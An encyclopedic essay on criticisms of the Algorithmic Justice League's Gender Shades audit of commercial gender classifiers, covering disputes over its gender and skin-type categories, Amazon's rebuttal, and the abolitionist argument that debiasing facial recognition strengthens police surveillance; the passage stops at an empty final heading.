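# Criticisms of the Algorithmic Justice League and the debate over debiasing or abolishing facial recognition

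## What did the Algorithmic Justice League measure, and what do its critics object to?

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is an American research and advocacy organisation that works against bias and harm in artificial intelligence. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded it in 2016 while a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. AJL is known mainly for one audit of commercial software that assigns a gender to a photographed face. The audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), found that the software misgendered up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Some critics object to the categories behind those figures. Others think nobody should want this kind of software to work better.

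Buolamwini came to the subject through an art project. In *Fighting the "coded gaze"*, a video for the Ford Foundation, she recalls building the Aspire Mirror, which would detect a face in a mirror and then display something such as an animal or a person who inspired her. The software struggled to detect her face but had no trouble when she put on a white mask. She coined the phrase "the coded gaze" for bias in AI that excludes people or discriminates against them, and her May 2016 article about it called for the movement that became AJL.

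In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind the 2018 paper, Buolamwini (2017) described the young Algorithmic Justice League's aims as publicising bias, building tools to find it, and reducing it by supplying better test sets and practices. Reducing bias in this way is usually called debiasing, which means changing the data, the model or the design so that a system's errors fall more equally across groups. The League's stated mission now also includes equipping advocates and strengthening the voice of affected communities.

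### Four tasks under one name

People use "facial recognition" for several different tasks, and much of the dispute over AJL depends on which one they mean. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer funded by a grant to AJL, uses the plural as an umbrella term and then distinguishes the tasks it covers.

Face detection, the most basic task, locates faces in an image without identifying the people. It can miss a face or report one that is not there. Gender classification labels a detected face, normally as "male" or "female", also without identifying the person. Related programs estimate age or sort facial expressions.

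Face recognition, in the strict sense, means matching a face to an identity, through either verification or identification. Verification compares one face with one other, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Identification searches a gallery, a stored set of faces with known identities, for the person in a new picture. In both forms, the program can match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. When the police run a search, a wrong match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

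Opponents worry most about identification, which is now done on the street. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how US immigration agents in Minnesota used Mobile Fortify, a phone tool, to scan the faces of people they encountered and search for them in several government databases.

The white mask exposed a failure of detection, *Gender Shades* tested classification, and the fear of police surveillance mostly concerns identification. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that popular reporting often confuses these tasks, and that many claims about the dangers of facial recognition are actually about software that characterises a face. An error rate for gender labels does not measure how often a system produces false matches, let alone how often those lead to false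 arrests.

The tasks are related, though. Detection comes first in most systems, so if a detector misses a dark-skinned face, the later steps fail too. The thesis also notes that recognition and classification had both improved through convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from large numbers of example images. And a gender label can help with identification by narrowing the part of the gallery a program has to search. Large errors in classification were therefore a good reason to suspect problems in recognition, but they weren't proof, and Buolamwini and Gebru left the question to further work.

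Classification can also harm people without identifying them by name. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites a press investigation which reported that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. Police could use such a tool to single people out by appearance without learning their names.

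### How the audit worked

The thesis gives practical reasons for testing gender labels, even if policing was the larger worry. Companies were selling gender classification with growing confidence, and an outsider could test it cheaply.

Buolamwini and Gebru first lacked a suitable set of test photographs. They looked at two existing benchmarks, the standard photo collections developers use to compare their systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a product could get most of them wrong and still have a respectable overall score.

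They built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). Parliamentarians are public figures whose portraits governments post under permissive licences, and these countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament. Choosing countries from opposite ends of the range of skin colour also made the contrast between lighter and darker faces sharper than in most populations.

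Three annotators, including the two authors, then labeled each face by gender and skin type. They judged gender by the member's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance in the photograph. For skin type they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin responds to ultraviolet light. The scale runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. A surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin labels.

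For the analysis, Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". Judging skin type from a photograph is imprecise, but with only two groups, a one-step error matters only at the border between types III and IV. Combining skin type with gender gave four intersectional subgroups: darker women (21.3% of the faces), darker men (25.0%), lighter women (23.3%) and lighter men (30.3%). The word "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that courts that consider race and sex separately can miss discrimination against, for example, Black women.

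In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a computer vision company based in China. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian developers tended to do better on the developers' own populations, and the researchers included Face++ to see whether the same held for gender classification. Each product labeled a face "male" or "female", and the researchers compared that answer with their own label.

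### What it found

Overall, Microsoft's product was right on 93.7% of the faces, Face++ on 90.0% and IBM's on 87.9%, but error rates varied widely by subgroup.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

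*Share of each group given the wrong gender label, from Buolamwini and Gebru.*

Darker women made up 21.3% of the faces in the benchmark but about 61% of IBM's errors. IBM's error rate for the roughly 271 darker women was 34.7%, or about 94 errors. The same calculation gives 38 errors for darker men, 21 for lighter women and one for lighter men, for a total of 154.

That arithmetic also indicates that each error rate is the share of a group that the product got wrong. The paper calls this rate "1-PPV", but PPV, or positive predictive value, is normally the share of a program's positive answers that are correct. Here it would be the share of faces labelled "female" that belonged to women. IBM's product labelled 177 darker-skinned women and 38 darker-skinned men as female, so its PPV for darker-skinned people was 177 out of 215, or 82.3%. The paper lists that number under "true positive rate",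 so the two headings appear to be swapped. The thesis supports this reading, since its female error rate for IBM equals the share of women whom the product labelled male. The apparent mix-up doesn't change the finding that IBM's product labelled roughly one in three darker-skinned women as male.

Skin colour alone cannot explain the Face++ row. Darker men did marginally better than lighter men, while women did worse than men at both ends of the scale. Women may have done worse partly because of where the company set its threshold, the score at which the program switches from one label to the other. A threshold that favours "male" will produce few errors on men and many on women. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that none of the three companies let customers adjust it. But a general tilt towards "male" would not explain why Face++ failed on 34.5% of darker women and only 6.0% of lighter women,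 so gender and skin colour have to be considered together.

The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately to check whether poor photographs explained it. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, but South Africa's were comparable to the European ones in resolution and had consistent lighting and pose. Its parliament also had the widest spread of skin types of the six. Among South African members, the error rate for darker women was 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. For lighter women it was zero on all three products, and for lighter men it was at most 1.6%.

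Only about 27 of the 437 South African members in this check were lighter-skinned women, and a system that makes no errors on 27 faces could have a true error rate of up to roughly 10%. That would still be well below the rates for darker women, so photo quality can hardly be the main explanation. But the check cannot isolate skin colour as the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the companies' training data.

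They also thought that the products would do worse on everyday pictures, since official portraits are among the easiest photographs of faces to analyze. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it. Outsiders also can't simply rerun the audit on the original faces now. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European data protection law now covers many of the portraits, so AJL has stopped distributing them. For the anniversary, AJL announced a release of the products' original answers instead.

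### Two different objections

*Gender Shades* called for debiasing as well as reporting measurements. Buolamwini and Gebru defined accountability as reporting how a system performs on each subgroup and "actively working to close performance gaps where they arise". Breland, whose essay on policing software appeared in excerpt on e-flux, calls this the "inclusion" approach and contrasts it with abolition, the position that nobody should build or use the technology. Some people who hold that position also want to abolish police and prisons.

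A moratorium halts a technology's use until stated conditions are met, while a ban sets no such conditions. In May 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption of facial recognition, and San Francisco passed a ban the same month.

The first objection to AJL's work is that its categories are wrong. The audit used two genders, inferred from names and appearance, and grouped six skin types into two. Critics argue that these categories measure unfairness poorly and that using them legitimizes labels the researchers should have challenged. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves called the binary view of gender reductionist. The second objection is that the aim is wrong. Software that reads dark-skinned faces as reliably as light-skinned ones is more useful to its operators, including the police, so an audit that helps companies fix their errors may strengthen surveillance of the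 people it was meant to protect.

Better labels would partly answer the first objection but not the second, which never depended on the numbers. Hassein (2017) argued against AJL's aim in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* on 15 August 2017, five days after Buolamwini submitted her thesis and six months before the paper appeared.

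## Do binary gender labels and Fitzpatrick skin types weaken the Gender Shades findings?

The error gaps in *Gender Shades* are too large for plausible labelling mistakes to explain. The objection to its gender categories is more serious, but it mainly weakens the advice to close the gaps, not the evidence that they existed. Amazon also objected in 2019 that gender classification is the wrong task to test, and this does limit what the audit can show about police searches.

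### The case against assigning gender from a face

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, another name for gender classification, published from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences. Of these, 55 (94.8%) assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that there are only two genders, 42 (72.4%) that a person's gender cannot change, and 35 (60.3%) that physical features determine it. The last two figures are lower largely because many papers never discussed those points. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture tagged as female showed a man in a wig, but did not consider that the person might be transgender.

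Keyes's main argument would hold even if the percentages were lower. A program that infers gender from a face assigns a gender without asking the person. Keyes argues that the existence of trans people shows that self-knowledge should decide a person's gender, even when everyone else assumes something different. Adding trans faces to the training data may reduce the errors, but the program will still assign gender without asking. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms" and advises designers not to build or deploy such systems.

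One possible response is that the label only describes how someone looks. Clarifai, an American company, called its feature "gender appearance" and used the labels "masculine" and "feminine". Buolamwini and Gebru similarly used "female" and "male" for people whom observers perceive as women or men. An error in their audit is then a disagreement between the software and human observers. But the companies they tested did not say whether their labels referred to gender identity or biological sex, and in some proposed uses the label is clearly meant as a fact about the person. Several of the papers that Keyes discusses suggest alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom or changing room. A mistaken alert could expose a trans person to questioning, exclusion or a call to the police.

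Keyes criticised the whole field but cited *Gender Shades* as evidence, not as an example of what was wrong. Because the software already did badly on dark-skinned women, Keyes expected bathroom alerts to be especially dangerous for trans women of colour. Keyes opposed the technology altogether but still called for an audit of the leading systems on trans people of different races, to find out how inaccurate they were.

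### How the software treats trans and non-binary people

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) carried out part of such an audit. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. They kept only clear pictures of a single face, at least three quarters visible. They then ran these through four commercial classifiers and counted how often each classifier's gender label matched the hashtag.

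| Product | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

*Share of photographs for which the label matched the hashtag, from Scheuerman and colleagues.*

For the other three hashtags, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary, accuracy was 0% by definition because none of the products had a correct label for them, a problem that more training data cannot fix.

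A trans man may well post under #man, so the first two columns are not purely cisgender (not trans), and some people who use #transman or #transwoman are also non-binary. People who say on Instagram that they are trans may look different, on average, from trans people who don't. Still, the people in the pictures chose the labels themselves, which answers one of Keyes's complaints about earlier research. The average error rate for trans men, 29.5%, is close to what *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women on the two worst products it tested.

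Trans people object to more than the inaccuracy of automatic gender recognition. In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 trans people. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a way such a system would benefit its users. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, in some cases because computers seem objective. Three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be better. One of the three participants who worked in technology said that adding categories would not help, because nobody can infer gender from appearance with any accuracy.

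The interviews included only thirteen people, recruited mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers, so they cannot show how common these views are. Participants were also responding largely to imagined scenarios. One hoped the technology might have some potential if designers could deal with its harms, and Scheuerman and colleagues add that a correct label might feel affirming to some trans men and women. But the interviews explain why a lower error rate would not satisfy many critics. Several participants feared surveillance by a system that could pick out trans people, and such a system would be more dangerous if it worked well.

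### Is it enough to disclose the problem?

Buolamwini and Gebru used two genders because the products they tested gave only two answers. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, this made the task particularly easy to assess statistically. The two researchers also wrote that the vendors' "reductionist" view of gender failed to address transgender identities.

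The binary gender categories leave people out, but they cannot explain the difference between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. IBM's product labelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women as male. For wrong gender labels to explain this, dozens of male members of parliament would have had to be mistaken for women, even though the annotators had names and titles as well as photographs.

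Disclosing these limitations does less to defend the paper's advice that companies should close the gaps. Companies have most reason to fix the errors that an audit counts, so one could close the gaps completely and still misgender trans people. Microsoft came close to doing so. Its product misgendered only 1.5% of darker-skinned women in the follow-up audit, according to VentureBeat, but labelled 27% of trans men as female in the Instagram test. The two tests used different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a good score on a binary benchmark doesn't guarantee accuracy for trans people.

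Disclosing the limits of binary gender labels has not ended their use. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, audited the make-up of two collections of face images and sorted everyone into men and women by the majority vote of three annotators. They acknowledged that this was limited and regretted the lack of data with more diverse genders. An auditor who only wants to expose a product's failures can reasonably use the product's own labels and say so. Once the audit becomes a standard for companies to meet, someone also has to justify classifying people by gender at all, and Buolamwini and Gebru later accepted that even accurate gender classification can cause harm.

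### Skin types and the line between III and IV

The skin categories raise a more ordinary measurement problem. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and because people in the same category can have very different skin. But Balestrio notes in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) that dermatologists developed the Fitzpatrick scale, a measure of sun response, in predominantly white populations. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves few for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru conceded that the scale is "skewed towards lighter skin" and fairly coarse for the rest of the world, but used it as a scientifically based starting point.

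The Fitzpatrick scale is also hard to apply to a photograph. A proper assessment uses a questionnaire and a spectrophotometer, which measures the light reflected by the skin, and someone looking at a portrait has neither. When Lafargue and colleagues had three non-experts label the faces in their audit, the annotators could hardly distinguish types III and IV and rarely all agreed, so the researchers merged the two types. *Gender Shades* puts type III in its "lighter" group and type IV in its "darker" group.

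The choice of countries matters at least as much here as the dermatologist's labels. All 224 members from Rwanda and Senegal fell into the darker group, and at least 95% of the members from each of the three Nordic countries fell into the lighter one. Only South Africa, with 437 members, had large numbers in both groups. But this choice also ties skin colour closely to nationality. The separate South African comparison helps with that problem, although doubtful cases between types III and IV are also most likely there.

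### What mislabelling would do to the results

Suppose that someone took IBM's results and swapped 10% of the darker women with 10% of the lighter women at random. The original error rates were 34.7% and 7.1%. Each new group would be a mixture, nine parts of the original group to one part of the other:

- Darker women: 0.9 × 34.7% + 0.1 × 7.1% = about 31.9%.
- Lighter women: 0.9 × 7.1% + 0.1 × 34.7% = about 9.9%.

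The gap would shrink from 27.6 percentage points to about 22. Swapping a share *p* of each group at random multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*p*, so at 50% it would disappear. If the published labels contained random mistakes, the true gap was larger than the published one. With 10% of each group mislabelled, the true gap would have been about 34.5 points.

Mistakes that are not random can do the opposite. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) audited speech recognition software on recordings of 112 students in India, and errors in the human transcripts made the software look worse on rural speakers than on urban ones. The transcribers, who were urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. When the software wrote down what the students actually said, the audit counted the differences as software errors. The gap disappeared after the researchers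 fixed the transcripts.

Something similar could happen with faces. Poor lighting might make a lighter-skinned woman look darker to the annotators and also make the software more likely to misgender her. The error would be counted in the darker group and widen the gap. This is a reasonable worry, since Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds noticeably changed how dark a person's skin appeared.

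However, it would take many such mistakes to produce IBM's result. The error rates for the two groups of women would be equal, at about 20%, only if about 49 of the 94 errors on darker women were actually errors on lighter women. Few of those 49 could plausibly come from Rwanda or Senegal, so nearly all would have to come from South Africa, where IBM made only about 51 errors on darker women. The dermatologist would have had to mislabel almost all of those 51 women as darker. A smaller bias in the labels is possible and could have changed the figures by a few points, but it cannot reasonably explain the whole gap.

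### Newer ways to measure skin

Researchers now have better tools than the Fitzpatrick scale. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale to cover the world's range of skin tones more fully. Balestrio reports research in which people, particularly those with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the alternatives. Other researchers also measure hue, because skin of the same lightness can vary in how red or yellow it is. Balestrio also describes a review of skin annotation in computer vision, which found that many studies did not account for disagreement between annotators. *Gender Shades* used three annotators but did not report how often they agreed.

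Some measures of skin colour avoid human judgement by using the image's pixels. The individual typology angle is arctan((*L** − 50)/*b**), converted to degrees, where *L** is lightness and *b** is the colour's position between blue and yellow. Lighter skin generally has a higher angle. In Lafargue and colleagues' images, the average angle followed the Fitzpatrick types, but the angles for different types overlapped. The angle also depends on the lighting.

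Researchers have not settled on a single replacement for the Fitzpatrick scale. Lafargue and colleagues kept it in 2025 because it is popular and has a clear medical definition, and because they thought the Monk scale's many shades made it harder to separate groups and detect bias. Balestrio's 2026 study of 3,200 pictures from two AI image generators combined the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales with PERLA, a colour palette from research on race in Latin America. It also corrected the pictures for the colour of the light. An audit like *Gender Shades* could now use the same methods to find out whether errors rise steadily as skin gets darker or mostly affect the darkest faces, which comparing two broad skin-tone groups cannot show.

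### Amazon's objection to the task

Even perfect labels would not help if the audit tested the wrong task. Amazon made this objection to the follow-up audit by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto. The audit found that Amazon's Rekognition misgendered 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, replied in January 2019 in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that facial analysis, which includes gender classification, and face recognition used different technology and training data, so it was a mistake to judge one by the other.

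Amazon was right on this narrow point. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini replied that companies should check every system that analyses faces for harmful bias. She also said the tasks are linked through face detection and narrowing a search, but these links don't show how often Rekognition would match the wrong person.

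Amazon's own evidence on face recognition was thin, though. AWS compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a set of a million images and found no false matches at a confidence threshold of 99%. A threshold that high also rejects some true matches, and Wood did not say how many were missed or break the results down by skin type. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did test recognition itself and, as Balestrio notes, found very large differences in false positive rates between demographic groups, confirming the suspicion that *Gender Shades* had raised.

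Wood's second complaint was about confidence scores, which show how sure a program is of an answer. He said that the researchers had not disclosed the threshold they used and that the results were very different at the recommended level. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington technology think tank, made the same objection, though it acknowledged that some systems had done worse on darker and female faces. The objection weakens the 31% figure somewhat if a careful customer would have discarded the least certain answers. It applies less to the original audit, because Microsoft and Face++ gave no confidence scores in it.

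IBM did give confidence scores. They were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 0.75 for darker-skinned women. A strict threshold would therefore have rejected more of the answers about darker-skinned women. This would have replaced some wrong labels with no label, but the service would still have worked less well for them. Buolamwini also pointed out that a program can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. For example, Scheuerman and colleagues found that Clarifai's product gave a score of 0.951 when it misgendered a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket.

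Users may ignore the recommended threshold. Amazon told police forces to use a 99% threshold for face recognition, but the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used one. The office later said that it treated the results only as leads and that officers made the final decisions.

Amazon also complained that the researchers had tested an old version of Rekognition. It had updated the software in November 2018 and tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It reported no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The update may well have been a real improvement, but Buolamwini objected that outsiders knew too little about the images to judge, and she asked how many customers had switched to the new version. Ethnic groups also contain a wide range of skin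 tones, so a test that averages results within each group can miss lower accuracy on the darkest faces.

In *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, Buolamwini (2019) began her reply with the point that Amazon's services "can be abused regardless of accuracy", a problem that better testing could not solve. Mass surveillance was among the uses that worried her most.

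## Does auditing facial recognition for bias help to improve surveillance?

Within months, vendors fixed many of the errors that AJL's researchers made public. But those errors were in gender labels, and the follow-up tests did not measure whether police searches also improved. Auditing could plausibly strengthen surveillance, but the evidence is indirect. The evidence is better that companies caused harm by collecting more faces in the name of inclusion.

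### The abolitionist argument

Hassein, a software developer and organiser in Brooklyn who wants to abolish police and prisons, addressed AJL by name. Hassein supported its goals in the abstract and sympathised with Buolamwini over the white mask, but asked who would benefit from software that reliably identified Black people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Police and other powerful institutions will control most of the facial recognition that matters.
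2. They will use it to watch Black people, and they will not use it to hold the police accountable.
3. Debiasing makes the software better at identifying Black people.
4. So debiasing helps these institutions watch Black people, who have no reason to support it.

To show how widely police already used facial recognition, Hassein cited Georgetown University research finding that police face recognition databases covered half of American adults, over 100 million people. Baltimore police had also used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising over Freddie Gray's death. Hassein thought that unreliable software might give Black people a temporary advantage by partly hiding them from the state. But Hassein still wanted change, and suggested demanding a ban on police use and building tools to fool the cameras, such as glasses that obscure the wearer's face.

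Hassein wrote before *Gender Shades* appeared, and the argument applies to that audit only if better gender labels also lead to better identification. This is technically possible. Toft Djanegara's *How do we want to be recognized?* describes "bias-aware" systems that first estimate a person's race or gender and then use that estimate to improve face recognition. The existence of such systems doesn't show that Microsoft, IBM or Face++ used their better gender labels this way.

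Other writers criticise debiasing in general. In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum (2018) discuss a system that works poorly on women of colour. They argue that representing these women equally merely helps to perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification". They also think that companies gain from admitting to bias, because everyone then treats it as one more drawback of an inevitable innovation, each improvement counts as a victory, and nobody asks whether to build the system at all. According to a summary by cApStAn, a language services firm, they wanted accountability mechanisms outside the companies and the option of shutting down harmful systems. Williams, in *Fitting the description*, also wants researchers to ask first whether some systems should exist.

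In The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way* (February 2019), Zoé Samudzi gave a historical example of better photographs of Black people helping a government to control them. South Africa's apartheid government used a Polaroid camera, the ID-2, to make the passbooks it used to control Black people's movements. The camera boosted its flash by 42% to make up for the extra light that darker skin absorbs.

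Toft Djanegara connects debiasing with "predatory inclusion", a term she credits to the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor. It refers to programmes that claim to include marginalised people but do them more harm than good. Taylor's book was about banks, the real estate industry and Black homeownership. Applied to facial recognition, the idea means that a lower error rate is a benefit only if the people the technology now covers are better off. Toft Djanegara cites *Gender Shades*, but she mainly criticises the researchers who responded to such audits by building bigger datasets.

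### Errors can also put people in jail

Only missed matches help people hide from the state. False matches lead police to innocent people. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, and were often highest for African American women. These errors don't help Black people avoid surveillance. However, the figures are seven years old and don't cover searches of a large gallery, so they don't show how large the gaps are in police searches today.

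A company can also debias a system without making more people identifiable. It can reduce false matches by raising the match threshold, though the system will then miss more true ones. If the company trains a better model instead, both kinds of error can fall, and Hassein's worry applies fully.

False matches have already led to arrests. In 2023, police arrested Richard Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Software had matched his photo to an image of the suspect, although he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. When Dillon joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. McConvey's (2026) *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee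 woman* describes a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no other evidence against her.

These are only the cases that came to light. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches police ran, and the count doesn't show how much racial gaps in accuracy contributed.

Samudzi rejected the argument that better software would prevent wrongful arrests. Samudzi wrote that police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description" and that the prison system is not mainly concerned with finding the right person. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, attributes a string of recent wrongful arrests both to faulty use of facial recognition and to a lack of investigative rigour. But a more accurate program might have spared the people arrested even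 if the police had been just as careless.

Software that fails to recognise someone can also harm them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) mention in *Saving Face* that transgender Uber drivers could not start work because a facial analysis system locked them out of their accounts. Brian Brackeen, who founded the facial recognition company Kairos, argued in Mic's *Brian Brackeen of Kairos on the importance of artificial intelligence* for software that recognises Black faces. He had a commercial interest in such software, but it also benefits people who need to unlock a phone or pass an identity check.

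### Rules instead of a ban

Some people would allow the police to use accurate software under strict rules. In Wired's *The facial recognition PR glosses over tech's addiction to policing* (2020), Babuta, of the British security think tank RUSI, argued that the question should always be what police want the technology for and whether it is a justifiable means to that end. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) blames police for treating the software's results as probable cause rather than as leads to investigate.

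A court ruling supports such a rule. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This reasoning doesn't depend on racial disparities, so it would protect people even if the software worked equally well on everyone.

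Rules only help if police follow them, though. According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police already had a policy against using a match alone to establish identity.

### What the audited companies fixed

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts *Gender Shades* as an external audit that led to positive change, because companies improved their products afterwards. An abolitionist could cite the same improvements as evidence that the audit did the companies' quality control for them.

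Raji and Buolamwini measured these improvements in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the follow-up audit to which Amazon objected. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent their paper, without the companies' names, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three companies' latest products. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. They counted errors only on faces that a product detected.

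| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 |

*Share of darker-skinned women misgendered, and the gap in percentage points between each product's best and worst subgroups, from Raji and Buolamwini.*

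IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. The three products' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so closing the gaps also made the products more accurate overall. In its own test, IBM found an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

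The audit probably prompted at least some of these changes. The changes came soon afterwards, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when announcing them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested their products on these portraits in 2017, so those products may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point.

In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on new pictures and several tasks. Their benchmark, CelebSET, had 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of skin tone and gender, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. Microsoft's product got the gender right in 99.94% of the pictures, with a gap of 0.25 percentage points between subgroups. Amazon's got it right in 99.75%, with a gap of 0.50 points. Clarifai's, which AJL's researchers had not audited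 before, had a gap of 19.1 points.

On age, which AJL's researchers had not tested before, the accuracy gaps between groups were 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, even though any answer within eight years counted as correct. This suggests that companies mainly fix the problems auditors measure. However, the celebrities' average age ranged from 32 for lighter women to 41 for darker men, and the researchers warned that age itself might explain some of the disparities. They also calculated each person's age from the photograph's upload date, which would give the wrong age for an old photograph.

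The researchers also had the products name the celebrity in each picture, which is closer to what police do. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with gaps of 3.9 points for Microsoft, 6.7 for Amazon and 10.5 for Clarifai. There are no earlier results for this task, so it's impossible to tell whether the audits affected identification. If improvements stay as narrow as the age results suggest, auditing gender labels does little to help police searches, but also little to protect people from other errors.

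### Collecting more faces

IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs to fix weaknesses that *Gender Shades* had exposed. Raji and colleagues point out that the pictures had Creative Commons licences, but neither the people in them nor those who uploaded them had agreed to their use for facial recognition. This is the clearest link between AJL's audit and the kind of harm its critics predicted.

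According to Toft Djanegara, Google's contractors sought face scans from Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta in return for $5 Starbucks gift cards. The activist Malkia Cyril objected to the aim as well as the method. In a comment to The Guardian that MediaJustice reproduces, Cyril said that "the goal should not be to improve the accuracy" of such an invasive system, because nobody should make it easier to use against people of colour.

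In another case that Raji and colleagues cite, a startup signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect the faces of millions of citizens from CCTV, airports, railway and bus stations, financial systems and a national face database. The deal comes close to what Hassein feared, since the state offered its citizens' faces without asking them, and the company would use the images to improve its product. There is no evidence, however, that *Gender Shades* led to the deal.

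Paying volunteers fairly would address the lack of consent in these cases, but not the objection to what companies and governments do with the better software. Auditors have a similar difficulty. Raji and colleagues drew CelebSET from a collection that had about 339,000 pictures of white people and 30,000 of Black people, so taking equal numbers from both groups exposed a much larger share of the pictures of Black people.

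### What audits contributed to withdrawals and bans

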